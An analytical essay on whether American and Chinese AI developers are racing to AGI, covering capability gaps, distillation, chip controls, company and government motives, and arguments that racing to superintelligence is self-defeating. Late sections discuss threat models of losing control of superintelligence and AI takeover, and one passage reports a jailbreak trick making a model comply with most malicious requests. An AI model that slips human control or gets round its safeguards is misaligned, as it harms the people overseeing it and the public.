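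Two tests of the same broad skill can show very different gaps between models. On one coding benchmark, Kimi scored 65.7% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4%. On another, which asks a model to rebuild an entire program, Kimi scored 31.5% and its closed competitor 65.0%. AISI found a smaller discrepancy in its cyber tests, where GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks but nearly seven months behind on a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI considers the longer test weaker evidence because it has fewer long tests, but long tasks are closer to what would matter in a war or in AI research.

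Public benchmarks probably understate how far followers trail the leaders. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on LessWrong, found that open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can train models on material that resembles a public test, and those that want to look competitive have a strong incentive to do so. The research firm SemiAnalysis adds that no fixed set of benchmarks can track the gap for long, since each reflects the period in which it was made.

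The true gap between two developers is the public gap, plus the time the leader keeps a finished model to itself, minus the time the follower does. Suppose the public gap is three months, the leader uses each new model internally for four months before releasing it, and the follower waits one month. The follower is then six months behind, twice the public gap. Raschka counts only publicly available models and warns that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

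### How followers catch up

Followers can often reconstruct a breakthrough from published research. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team with limited information came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release. Several companies likewise built their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1, and some trained theirs with several times less computing power.

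People who change jobs take with them knowledge that papers leave out, such as which promising ideas failed. But the leaders gain from these moves too. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Leaders also read followers' papers. Epoch AI therefore doubts that copying ideas helps followers enough to make up for having a tenth of the computing power.

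Rivals can catch up much faster through theft. A model's weights are a file, and anyone who steals it has the finished model without paying to train it. Stolen designs and code are less useful at first but help with later models. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a Google engineer with copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. Successful thefts can stay secret, so nobody can tell how much of the measured catching up is due to theft.

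Some developers publish their models' weights. Competitors can continue training those models instead of starting from nothing, which puts anyone with enough hardware only a few months behind. However, the weights don't show how to build the next model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for the training data.

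Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a better one. A follower can send the leader's model many questions and train its own model on the answers. DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into a somewhat smaller one that scored 94% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with R1's 97%. The smallest distilled version, with about a twenty-fifth of R1's active parameters, still scored 84% on that benchmark, but only 34% on a harder set of science questions, where R1 scored 72%.

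Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of distilling its models. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (fragments of text) from Claude, when about 4 billion are enough to distill R1. However, Nathan Lambert points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that a teacher model's outputs sometimes make the student model worse, and he considers distillation a research problem in its own right. Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the computing power a follower needs several-fold, but not tenfold. Distillation is also the channel a leader can most easily close, by keeping its best model to itself or selling it only to chosen customers.

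### What holds followers back

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI. The gap is due partly to money and partly to American export controls on advanced chips.

Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, cites an analysis of the product plans of Nvidia and Huawei, the American and Chinese chipmakers. According to that analysis, the chips Huawei produces will have 4% of the total computing power of those Nvidia produces in 2026, and 2% in 2027. The paper also cites a study estimating that if the United States tightened its restrictions, it would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

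The Huawei figures leave out the chips Google and Amazon design for themselves, which would make the American advantage larger, and the Nvidia chips Chinese developers use, which would make it smaller, so they are not a comparison of the two countries. Prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. The controls do not prevent this because they cover selling chips, not renting them remotely.

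Smuggling and chip sales to China could greatly reduce the US advantage in new computing power. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* reports projections for 2026 by the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China. With smuggling at its usual rate, it would add 10 times as much, and if Nvidia could sell China its better chips, only about twice as much.

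Anthropic uses its figures to argue for stricter export controls, which would also hamper some of its competitors. But people subject to the controls complain of the same shortage. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

Astral Codex Ten equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years, which is longer than the seven months Epoch AI measured. Distillation could explain the difference. If it meant a follower needed only a third of the computing power, the remaining disadvantage would be about 3.3-fold, or roughly six to 12 months at the same rate. This is only a rough consistency check, but it suggests that followers stay close by copying and would fall further behind if they could not.

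### Inventing AI and using it

Some sceptics think the length of a lead is the wrong thing to worry about. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity, which transformed the world over decades and stayed under human control. They distinguish better AI methods from useful products built on them, and both from the slow changes in how people and organisations work. Factory owners who replaced steam engines with electric motors gained little until they rearranged their factories around the motors, which took decades. Adoption is slower still where mistakes can do serious harm, as in medicine. Much of the knowledge an AI would need is also unwritten, so its makers can gather it only by putting the AI to use.

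If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, knowledge of how to build AI will keep spreading, and a company with a much better model in its laboratory will not gain much power over the rest of the world before others have one too. They also expect adoption to lag well behind models' test scores.

The evidence supports the theory on the spread of knowledge, at least for released models, but is more mixed on adoption. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work and concluded that they could not yet automate that work. Revenue from language models is also still tiny compared with America's GDP. In software, however, change has been very fast, and Claude already writes most of Anthropic's new code. With access to Mythos Preview, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A defender of the theory could call software an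 exception because it is easy to change and needs no new factories, but it is an important one, since AI research consists largely of writing and running software.

Mythos Preview also shows that a short lead can be useful. Anthropic first gave the model only to trusted organisations, which found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before an open model reached similar abilities five months later. A developer or government with worse intentions could have used that time to attack the same software.

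In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the largest gains come from general-purpose technologies, which improve many industries at once, and go to the country that spreads them most widely. A common view is that countries rise by dominating invention in the most important new industries. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economy because it used machine tools and interchangeable parts in one industry after another. Japan led in consumer electronics in the 1980s but never overtook the United States, which made better use of computers across its economy. According to Ding, training large numbers of ordinary engineers mattered more than having a few brilliant inventors.

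Ding's theory predicts that a country with the second-best AI could gain more than the country with the best if it used AI more widely. Astral Codex Ten describes Chinese strategy as a similar bet, called "fast follow", in which China would accept models one to two years behind America's but put them into factories, robots and drones sooner. Ding is less sure that China would win such a contest, since he has argued that it is worse at spreading technologies than at inventing them.

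It is too early to test Ding's theory on AI, because the shifts he describes took decades. The early evidence is mixed. Cheap open models are popular, and one investor told Axios that they will eventually handle 95% of businesses' queries. But Anthropic notes that businesses have been slower to adopt China's open models than the best closed ones. It accepts that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster, though it considers model quality most important.

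### A six-month lag at different speeds

People who expect an intelligence explosion reply that today's short gaps are weak evidence about the gaps after AI takes over AI research, when a lag of the same number of months would mean a much wider gap in ability.

Suppose a follower is always six months behind, and its AI can now do tasks that take a person one working day. The length of tasks AI can do has recently been doubling about every four months, so the leader is one and a half doublings ahead. The table shows what the leader's AI can do at that pace and at faster ones.

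| Pace of progress | Doublings in six months | Follower's AI can do | Leader's AI can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 1.5 | 1 day of work | 3 days of work |
| 3 times today's | 4.5 | 1 day of work | 4 to 5 weeks of work |
| 10 times today's | 15 | 1 day of work | 126 years of work |

At today's pace, the follower can make up much of its disadvantage by splitting a three-day job into smaller ones. At ten times the pace, the leader's AI could do by itself a job that would take a person more than a lifetime. Job length would probably stop being a useful measure before then, but six months at that pace would still bring as much progress as five years do now, roughly the difference between the models of late 2021, a year before ChatGPT, and those of late 2026.

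The example assumes that the lag stays at six months. If the follower instead stayed one and a half doublings behind, its lag at the fastest pace would shrink to 18 days, and the leader would be no further ahead in ability than it is now. Some ways of catching up might speed up like this, since a follower's own AI could help it reconstruct a rival's methods. Others would not, because building a data centre or a chip factory takes years. In Epoch AI's example, even a company that learned a rival's method at once might need three months for a new training run.

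The length of the tasks AI models can complete used to double every seven months and now doubles every four. As the pace increased, Epoch AI's estimate of how far open models lag behind rose from three months to four. Together, these changes mean that the leader's longest task, once about 1.3 times as long as the follower's, is now twice as long. Mozilla, however, fitted separate trends to open and closed models and found that task length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up completely in about 11 months. Both calculations are based on too few models to be worth much as forecasts.

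All these gaps date from a period when companies sold their best models and people did most of the research. A leader that kept its best AI to itself and used it to build the next one would prevent rivals from distilling it and would have fewer human researchers to lose to them. Epoch AI points out that the leader's advantage in chips would also matter more, because a company with ten times its rivals' computing power could run far more AI researchers.

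## Whether companies and governments are racing to AGI

A developer that keeps its best AI to itself gives up sales, so it would do this only if it valued a lead over its rivals more than the money. It isn't obvious that any developer does. Talk of a race doesn't prove that companies and governments are racing to AGI. They may not be hurrying at all, or they may be hurrying for profit or security without caring much about AGI.

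### What the companies have said

OpenAI's founders wanted to keep somebody else from building AGI first. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first" (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, compiled by a forum user). Google had bought DeepMind the year before. In 2016, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016*. In another 2016 email, which OpenAI (2024) published, he thought DeepMind's chance of creating a "deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years, and he wanted OpenAI to have a "high sense of urgency".

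By 2017 OpenAI's founders also feared one another. They were planning a for-profit company, and Musk wanted to own most of it and run it. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote to him that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship", as quoted in *OpenAI Email Archives*. They shared his worry that Hassabis might create one, but thought it was a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk could become the dictator. They told him the proposed structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" (ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*).

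The emails are good evidence that these people believed in a winner-take-all race, because they were writing to each other and not to customers or regulators. But the emails are a selection, since OpenAI published its batch to answer Musk's lawsuit.

OpenAI's statements to the government at the time are weaker evidence. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts a New Yorker report that Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

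In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race that left too little time for safety. It promised that if a safety-conscious project with good values came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cites this promise and the company's cap on investors' returns, which was meant to remove the temptation to take catastrophic risks for unlimited profit.

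OpenAI gave up the cap because it needed money. In late 2024 it announced $6.6 billion in new funding, which would turn into debt unless it restructured so that investors could own shares without a limit on profits (Fortune, 2026). The promise to stop competing and help was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but it is missing from *Our principles*, which chief executive Sam Altman published that April. Altman (2026) expects only that OpenAI will at times have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. He doesn't say what would prompt this or offer to stop competing. He attributes OpenAI's enormous purchases of computing power to a belief in universal prosperity, without mentioning rivals. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* notes that the principles also justify OpenAI's business decisions.

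In *2028*, Anthropic objects to the word "race", arguing that it wrongly suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. Yet the same paper urges the United States and its allies to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" while they still can. It argues that if American and Chinese developers were about equally advanced, they would release models faster and with less testing, and governments would be afraid to regulate them. Armstrong's model gives this some support, because in it rivals skimp on safety the most when they know they are equally capable. Anthropic also proposes to get the lead mainly by restricting China's access to chips and American models, which would not require American developers to hurry. But China could hardly be expected to see this as different from racing. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, in The Cairo Review, points out that Amodei himself warned in 2017 that a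 race between the two countries "can create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen".

### What the companies have done

A company that fears losing would probably relax its precautions when its rivals do. OpenAI and Anthropic have both written this possibility into their safety policies. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has let the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risk had changed, and to announce the adjustment publicly. Anthropic's 2024 policy had a similar exception, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the danger. In Tan's model, a country likewise leaves the catastrophe out of its decision because its rival is about to cause it anyway.

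In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to unilaterally stop training more capable models if its safeguards were not ready for them. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made little sense for the company to bind itself this way while competitors pressed ahead. The company also argued that if careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace.

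This argument is a fair description of a collective action problem, though a company that only wanted to keep selling its products would make it too. It is a better argument against stopping than against slowing down, since a slightly slower developer might still reach AGI first with a safer system.

On 18 November 2026 the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision. The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026) that Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark had signed. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, so they presumably disagree about what Anthropic should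 do instead.

The accusation is partly true by Anthropic's own figures, which show Claude doing a growing share of the company's AI research. But Amodei had already called for laws that would slow every leading developer, including Anthropic. A company that only wanted to beat its rivals would have little reason to call for such laws, unless it expected them to hurt its rivals more.

### How much profit alone would explain

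AI companies would have strong reasons to hurry even if nobody had ever thought of AGI. Companies in many industries release products early, poach each other's staff and lobby against regulation. Leading models on OpenRouter lose customers so quickly that spending an extra three months on testing may cause a company to miss most of the period when its model would have sold best.

The scale of investment is harder to judge. For 2026, Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). The total, about $740 billion, is almost nine times the annual rate of revenue from language models, which were bringing in about $21 billion a quarter worldwide at the start of the year.

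An investor could approve all of this spending because they expect AI to be a very large business, even if they don't expect AGI. If revenue from language models tripled every year, it would exceed $740 billion within two years. These companies also use their data centres for advertising, search and cloud services, and can rent out any capacity they don't need.

OpenAI's founders were already very worried in 2015, when they had nothing to sell, so commercial rivalry doesn't explain their concern. In July 2017 Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, sent Musk and Brockman a plan that OpenAI later published. He wanted to go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 as soon as possible and to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". With enough money, he wrote, OpenAI had a real chance of "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". He thought the hardware for AGI might cost less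 than $10 billion in total. He saw the for-profit company as a way to get the money to build AGI.

The developers' effort to automate AI research is the best recent sign that they still want more than sales. OpenAI has set a date for building an automated AI researcher, which would be an unusual goal for a company that only wanted to sell office software. This evidence is not conclusive, because automating research would also cut the cost of developing ordinary products.

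A company's pursuit of AGI is difficult to separate from its pursuit of customers, because it needs customers and investors to pay for the work and needs the best model to attract customers. This matters for any attempt to slow AI development, since most of the commercial pressure to release models quickly would remain even if developers agreed that AGI was a century away.

### The United States government

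American officials talk constantly about a race but disagree about its goal. Under President Biden, some thought the goal was AGI. According to Transformer, after the release of ChatGPT it became popular in policy circles to think that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got there first would have a decisive strategic advantage. The administration restricted sales of advanced chips to slow China. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen of Axios, who wrote in January 2025 that Biden's senior officials spoke publicly about ethics and jobs but privately calculated every move "to keep China from beating us to the AI punch".

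The most explicit call for a race came in 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Rendall and colleagues report that the commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, dedicated to "racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability". The recommendation was not binding, and private companies still do nearly all the work on frontier models. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026 is more than a hundred times the Pentagon's 2024 request.

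President Trump's administration talks much more about racing but is much less interested in AGI. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, opens by saying that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance". But the plan describes the winner as the country with "the largest AI ecosystem", which will set standards and gain economic and military benefits. *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) objects that such a contest has no finish line, unlike the space race to which the plan compares it. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then in charge of AI policy at the White House, described winning as having the world run on American technology instead of China's (Transformer).

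The administration's conduct fits the goal of gaining market share better than the goal of reaching AGI first. A government that expected the first AGI to settle the balance of power would be reluctant to sell its rival the chips needed to build one. Yet Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) recounts that in 2025, within weeks of publishing the Action Plan, the administration decided to resume sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China. The administration later allowed sales of the better H200 under some conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the United States has not consistently been racing either.

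A race for market share can still reduce safety. Two decisions by the Trump administration did not require anyone to believe that AGI was near. Trump rescinded Biden's safety reporting requirements for AI companies soon after taking office. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered the military to adopt AI faster and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

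Companies have encouraged the government to think in terms of a race, often for opposite purposes. Anthropic says that America will win by keeping chips from China, while Nvidia says that it will win by selling them. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". In its advice on the Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used the rivalry to argue for policies ranging from new data centres to looser copyright rules. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the framing a critical asset for American AI firms because it wins them government patronage. The companies may believe what they say, but the claim supports policies they already wanted, so their repeating it is poor evidence that it is true.

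### China's aims

China's government announced in 2017 that it wanted the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030. It is much less clear whether it also wants to be first to AGI. Its most detailed national strategy for AI, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. The strategy focuses on using AI across the economy, partly to cope with an ageing population. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" towards general AI.

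Other official statements are consistent with this. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and nobody won with those technologies just by inventing them first. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests wide use more than a superhuman machine.

Public plans are weak evidence about secret ones, as the Manhattan Project did not appear in any public plan. Governments' conduct is more informative, partly because large data centres are hard to hide. Transformer reports that the Chinese government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which it would have to do to develop AGI at scale in the way that Americans imagine. Rendall and colleagues add that neither China nor the United States has shown the secrecy and technology controls that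 characterised the nuclear arms race.

The leaders of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, name AGI as their goal, but these companies have invested far less than their American rivals. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion by early 2026, including from its stock market listing, whereas Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Chinese scientists also disagree more about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that ever larger language models will lead to AGI and thinks AGI needs a body to act in the physical world. Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, agrees that it needs a body.

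Low investment might reflect a lack of means rather than ambition. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that staking everything on computing power would make no sense for Chinese developers, who have fewer advanced chips and less money. If she is right, their restraint is partly a result of American export controls, and they might behave more like OpenAI if they could buy more chips.

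Chinese developers certainly work hard to keep up. Anthropic says that the three it accuses of distillation used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models, according to Arbel and Tokson. But copying a leader's model is a better way to sell a competitive product than to get to AGI first. Moonshot's decision in November 2026 to publish the weights of its best model is also strange behaviour for a company that expects the winner to take everything, because its rivals can now use that model too. (In May, Anthropic thought Chinese developers were starting to keep their best models to themselves, which would fit an AGI race better.)

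Anthropic puts more weight on the government's motives. It points out that Beijing has spent tens of billions of dollars on AI and chips, and that the Chinese army buys commercial AI to coordinate drone swarms and help with hacking. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a trillion-yuan investment announcement by the Bank of China, and a Reuters report that China told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. These are signs of serious competition with America, some of it military, but they do not show that the Chinese government expects one system to decide the outcome.

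The case that China isn't racing to AGI relies rather heavily on one group of researchers. Transformer's article is based on a paper its author co-wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, and Rendall and colleagues also rely partly on his work. Still, those who say China is racing have produced little direct evidence that its leaders want to reach AGI first, and the burden of proof should fall on anyone who uses such a race to justify taking risks.

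### Whether talk of a race creates one

If China is not racing to AGI, American officials who insist that it is may persuade it to start. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the dangers of an actual race from those of the race narrative. They recognised that the rhetoric reflected some real changes, as companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced its ambitions. Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), concluding that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall et al.).

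Arbel and Tokson explain how the story of an AI race could come true. One government invests in AI because it fears the other. The other can't tell whether this investment is defensive, so it invests more too. The first government then has evidence for its fear, which it lacked at the start. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race*, a Cambridge essay collection, similarly argues that the race framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can be self-fulfilling, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*.

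Describing AI development as a race can also weaken the people in the other country who want to go slowly. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House released its Action Plan. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about global dominance made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules (Transformer). This is one person's remark, but the effect it describes could occur well before either government changes its budget.

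The history of the American companies is better evidence of a race. Altman and Musk helped found OpenAI because they feared that Google would win. Researchers alarmed by OpenAI's pace left to found Anthropic, and Musk started xAI in 2023 after falling out with the others. People worried about who might win thus added three competitors to the race. Someone would probably have built models like theirs for profit anyway, but perhaps not so soon.

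It is harder to show that talk of a race has had this effect on China. China's 2017 AI plan, which alarmed Washington, came before most of the American rhetoric. American export controls have probably done more than speeches to convince Chinese leaders that they must build their own chips. It would be more accurate to blame the policies that follow from belief in a race than the word "race" itself.

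During the Cold War, the United States twice reacted to an arms race that was largely imaginary. At a Moscow air show in 1955, Soviet bombers flew past spectators, circled back out of sight and flew past again. American analysts went on to predict a far larger fleet than the Soviet Union ever built, and the United States expanded its own bomber force to close this "bomber gap". A few years later came the supposed missile gap, which ended with the United States ten times ahead. The highest estimates of Soviet missiles came from the US Air Force, which would operate many of the American missiles built in response. Rendall and colleagues see a resemblance to today's technology industry, whose privileged information and interest in competition give it the means and motive to exaggerate a foreign threat.

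The comparison with the missile gap is imperfect because American analysts overestimated how many weapons the Soviet Union had, but nobody doubted that it wanted them. In AI, the dispute is about what China's government wants. Outsiders can measure the country's abilities fairly well because its companies publish so many of their models. Satellite photographs eventually disproved the missile gap, but photographs of a data centre can't show what its owner hopes to do with it.

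People who favour preparing for a race reply that a rival's intentions can change quickly. The Soviet atomic bomb programme, for example, was small until the United States destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945, and Stalin made it a top priority within weeks. Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the Chinese Communist Party would sooner or later recognise the importance of AGI. An American government that relied on China's present indifference could be unprepared for a similar shift, especially if a dramatic advance in the United States prompted the change.

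The reply is sound, but abilities change more slowly than intentions. The Soviet Union still took another four years to test a bomb. China would start much closer, since its best models have recently been months behind America's, but it would need millions more chips, which it can't make or smuggle in a few weeks. A government worried that China might suddenly decide to race can watch for new data centres and for orders that bring scattered computing power under state control. It can also protect its own models from theft. These precautions would be useful if China did begin to race, and they give it less reason to begin than a public promise to achieve global dominance does.

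## Whether racing makes sense if the winner could dominate

Several critics of racing grant, for the sake of argument, that the first state to build superintelligence could dominate all the others. They still think racing is a mistake, because the prospect of dominance makes the race more dangerous as well as making victory more valuable.

### The case for a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that if a dictator won the race to superintelligence, the regime might last indefinitely. Dictatorships have always been vulnerable to coups and popular revolts, but a dictator with superintelligence could have soldiers and police who never disobey. Aschenbrenner says he doesn't know what the right values are, and he favours democracy because it allows societies to experiment and correct their errors.

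Aschenbrenner also takes the danger of losing control of AI seriously, and treats it as a reason to get ahead. During an intelligence explosion, developers might need to stop for six months to make sure they can trust their systems, or to devote much of their computing power to safety research. A country two years ahead could do either and keep its lead, whereas a six-month pause would put a country with a two-month lead four months behind. He calls using part of the lead for safety "cashing in".

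He considers a treaty "fanciful." He argues that Cold War arms control worked in the 1980s because each side kept thousands of warheads and would have gained little by secretly building more. An agreement to have no warheads would be much less stable, since the first to cheat would have a monopoly. He thinks a ban on superintelligence would have the same weakness if a few months of secret work could be decisive. He would therefore have the United States negotiate once it was clearly going to win. It would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and in return China would accept safety rules and limits on the technology's spread. His model is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, which offered countries help with peaceful nuclear technology and was backed by American military power.

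Anthropic made a less warlike case in its May 2026 paper. It wants democracies to be 12 to 24 months ahead of China by 2028, so that China could not match a powerful American model released that year until 2029 or 2030. Democracies would use that time to repair their defences and set rules. Anthropic argues that repression has always required many people to carry it out, and that AI could remove this limit. It also thinks China would be more willing to cooperate on safety if it were far behind.

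Anthropic argues that a close contest would weaken safety, partly because of what American companies would do under pressure and partly because of their rivals' habits. As of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any results of safety tests. When testers at a US government centre used a common trick for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are a good reason to worry about misuse of Chinese models. They are weaker evidence about loss of control, because a developer whose models often comply with criminals' requests may be no worse than others at controlling a much more capable system.

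Aschenbrenner wants the United States to build AI as fast as it can. Anthropic's plan relies more on holding China back. Holding China back doesn't require American developers to cut safety work, but it gives a government that fears domination much the same reason to resist.

### Whether anyone would spend the lead on safety

A lead makes the world safer only if the country that holds it slows down at the critical moment. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States would. President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and they see little sign that his administration cares whether superintelligence would do what people want. They also find it unclear how Aschenbrenner's settlement would come about. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking an attack, and then either intimidate China into accepting its terms or disarm it without unacceptable losses.

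Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing also makes it harder to benefit from safety research. They use a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as its AI is no more capable than the developer knows how to handle. Safety research raises this limit, and testing shows how close the AI is to it. But a test that reveals danger is useful only to a developer who is prepared to stop. And if racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI, or use it for safety work, before the next one replaces it.

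Supporters of racing reasonably reply that researchers may need very capable AI to learn how to control it, and that such AI could do much of the safety research itself, so slowing down would delay the solution as well as the danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that technical research deals with only one of the catastrophes they fear, a takeover by AI with the wrong goals. An obedient AI could still serve a tyrant or provoke a preventive war. Rapid changes could pile up until society can't cope, or people could gradually hand over so many decisions that they no longer control anything important. Preventing these outcomes requires legislatures to pass laws, governments to negotiate and institutions to adapt, and faster AI research does little to speed that up.

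The evidence so far partly supports both sides. In limiting the release of Mythos Preview, Anthropic behaved roughly as Aschenbrenner hopes a leader will. But keeping a finished model from most customers is much easier than stopping work on the next one, and Anthropic no longer promises to stop. OpenAI's two-week pause in training is closer to what he has in mind, though it was far shorter than six months and followed an accident.

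A leader may also not know how far ahead it is. Rendall and his co-authors point out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. A government that believes it is two years ahead, but fears its lead is only two months, would find it hard to pause for six months.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, give the most systematic argument that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. They accept that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this, act rationally and care most about their own survival. They argue that there would be no strong reason to race without these assumptions, but that the same assumptions imply a state that races should expect serious trouble from its rivals, from the AI and from its own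 leaders.

The trouble with rivals is that they would have to act before the project was finished. If an American superintelligence could disable China's nuclear weapons, China might judge a limited attack on the project less dangerous than letting it succeed. Katzke and Futerman find only three ways to race without a large risk of war, and none of them helps the case for racing:

- The rival might not realise how important superintelligence is. But then it isn't racing, and there is no need to beat it.
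- The state might hide its project. But the project would need enormous data centres, a great deal of electricity and many researchers, so a rival would probably notice.
- The rival might expect to win. But then the race is close, and there is no comfortable lead to spend on safety.

Espionage presents a similar problem. If a rival's spies can steal the work, the lead disappears, and if they can't, the rival has more reason to use force. Moving everything to one heavily guarded site would make theft harder but would also give an attacker a single target.

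Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a state would start a preventive war. Most politicians are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it, an attack might not destroy the rival's programme, and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. It is hard to imagine either risking annihilation to stop what looks like ordinary commercial research. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and they think an attack would become much more likely if an intelligence explosion were clearly under way.

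They are at least as worried about an unplanned war. A government short of time might let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons. Since nobody can measure AI power reliably, both sides in a crisis might believe they would win, and one might not know that the other had already hacked its systems. The crisis could easily be over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Aschenbrenner doesn't dispute the danger. He expects the incentives for a first strike to be "tremendous", at least at first, and thinks a narrow American victory would probably be pyrrhic.

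Katzke and Futerman argue that people are more likely to lose control of superintelligence if the winner's advantage is decisive, though they take no position on how likely that loss is. An AI that could defeat every army could also defeat the army of the state that built it. To give one state such an advantage, the AI would also have to improve too fast for any rival to keep up, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that an intelligence explosion might therefore leave nobody able to use the advantage. The argument is good, but it shows only that the risk is higher than in a slower race. Someone who thinks the risk would still be about 1% could accept the whole argument and want to race anyway.

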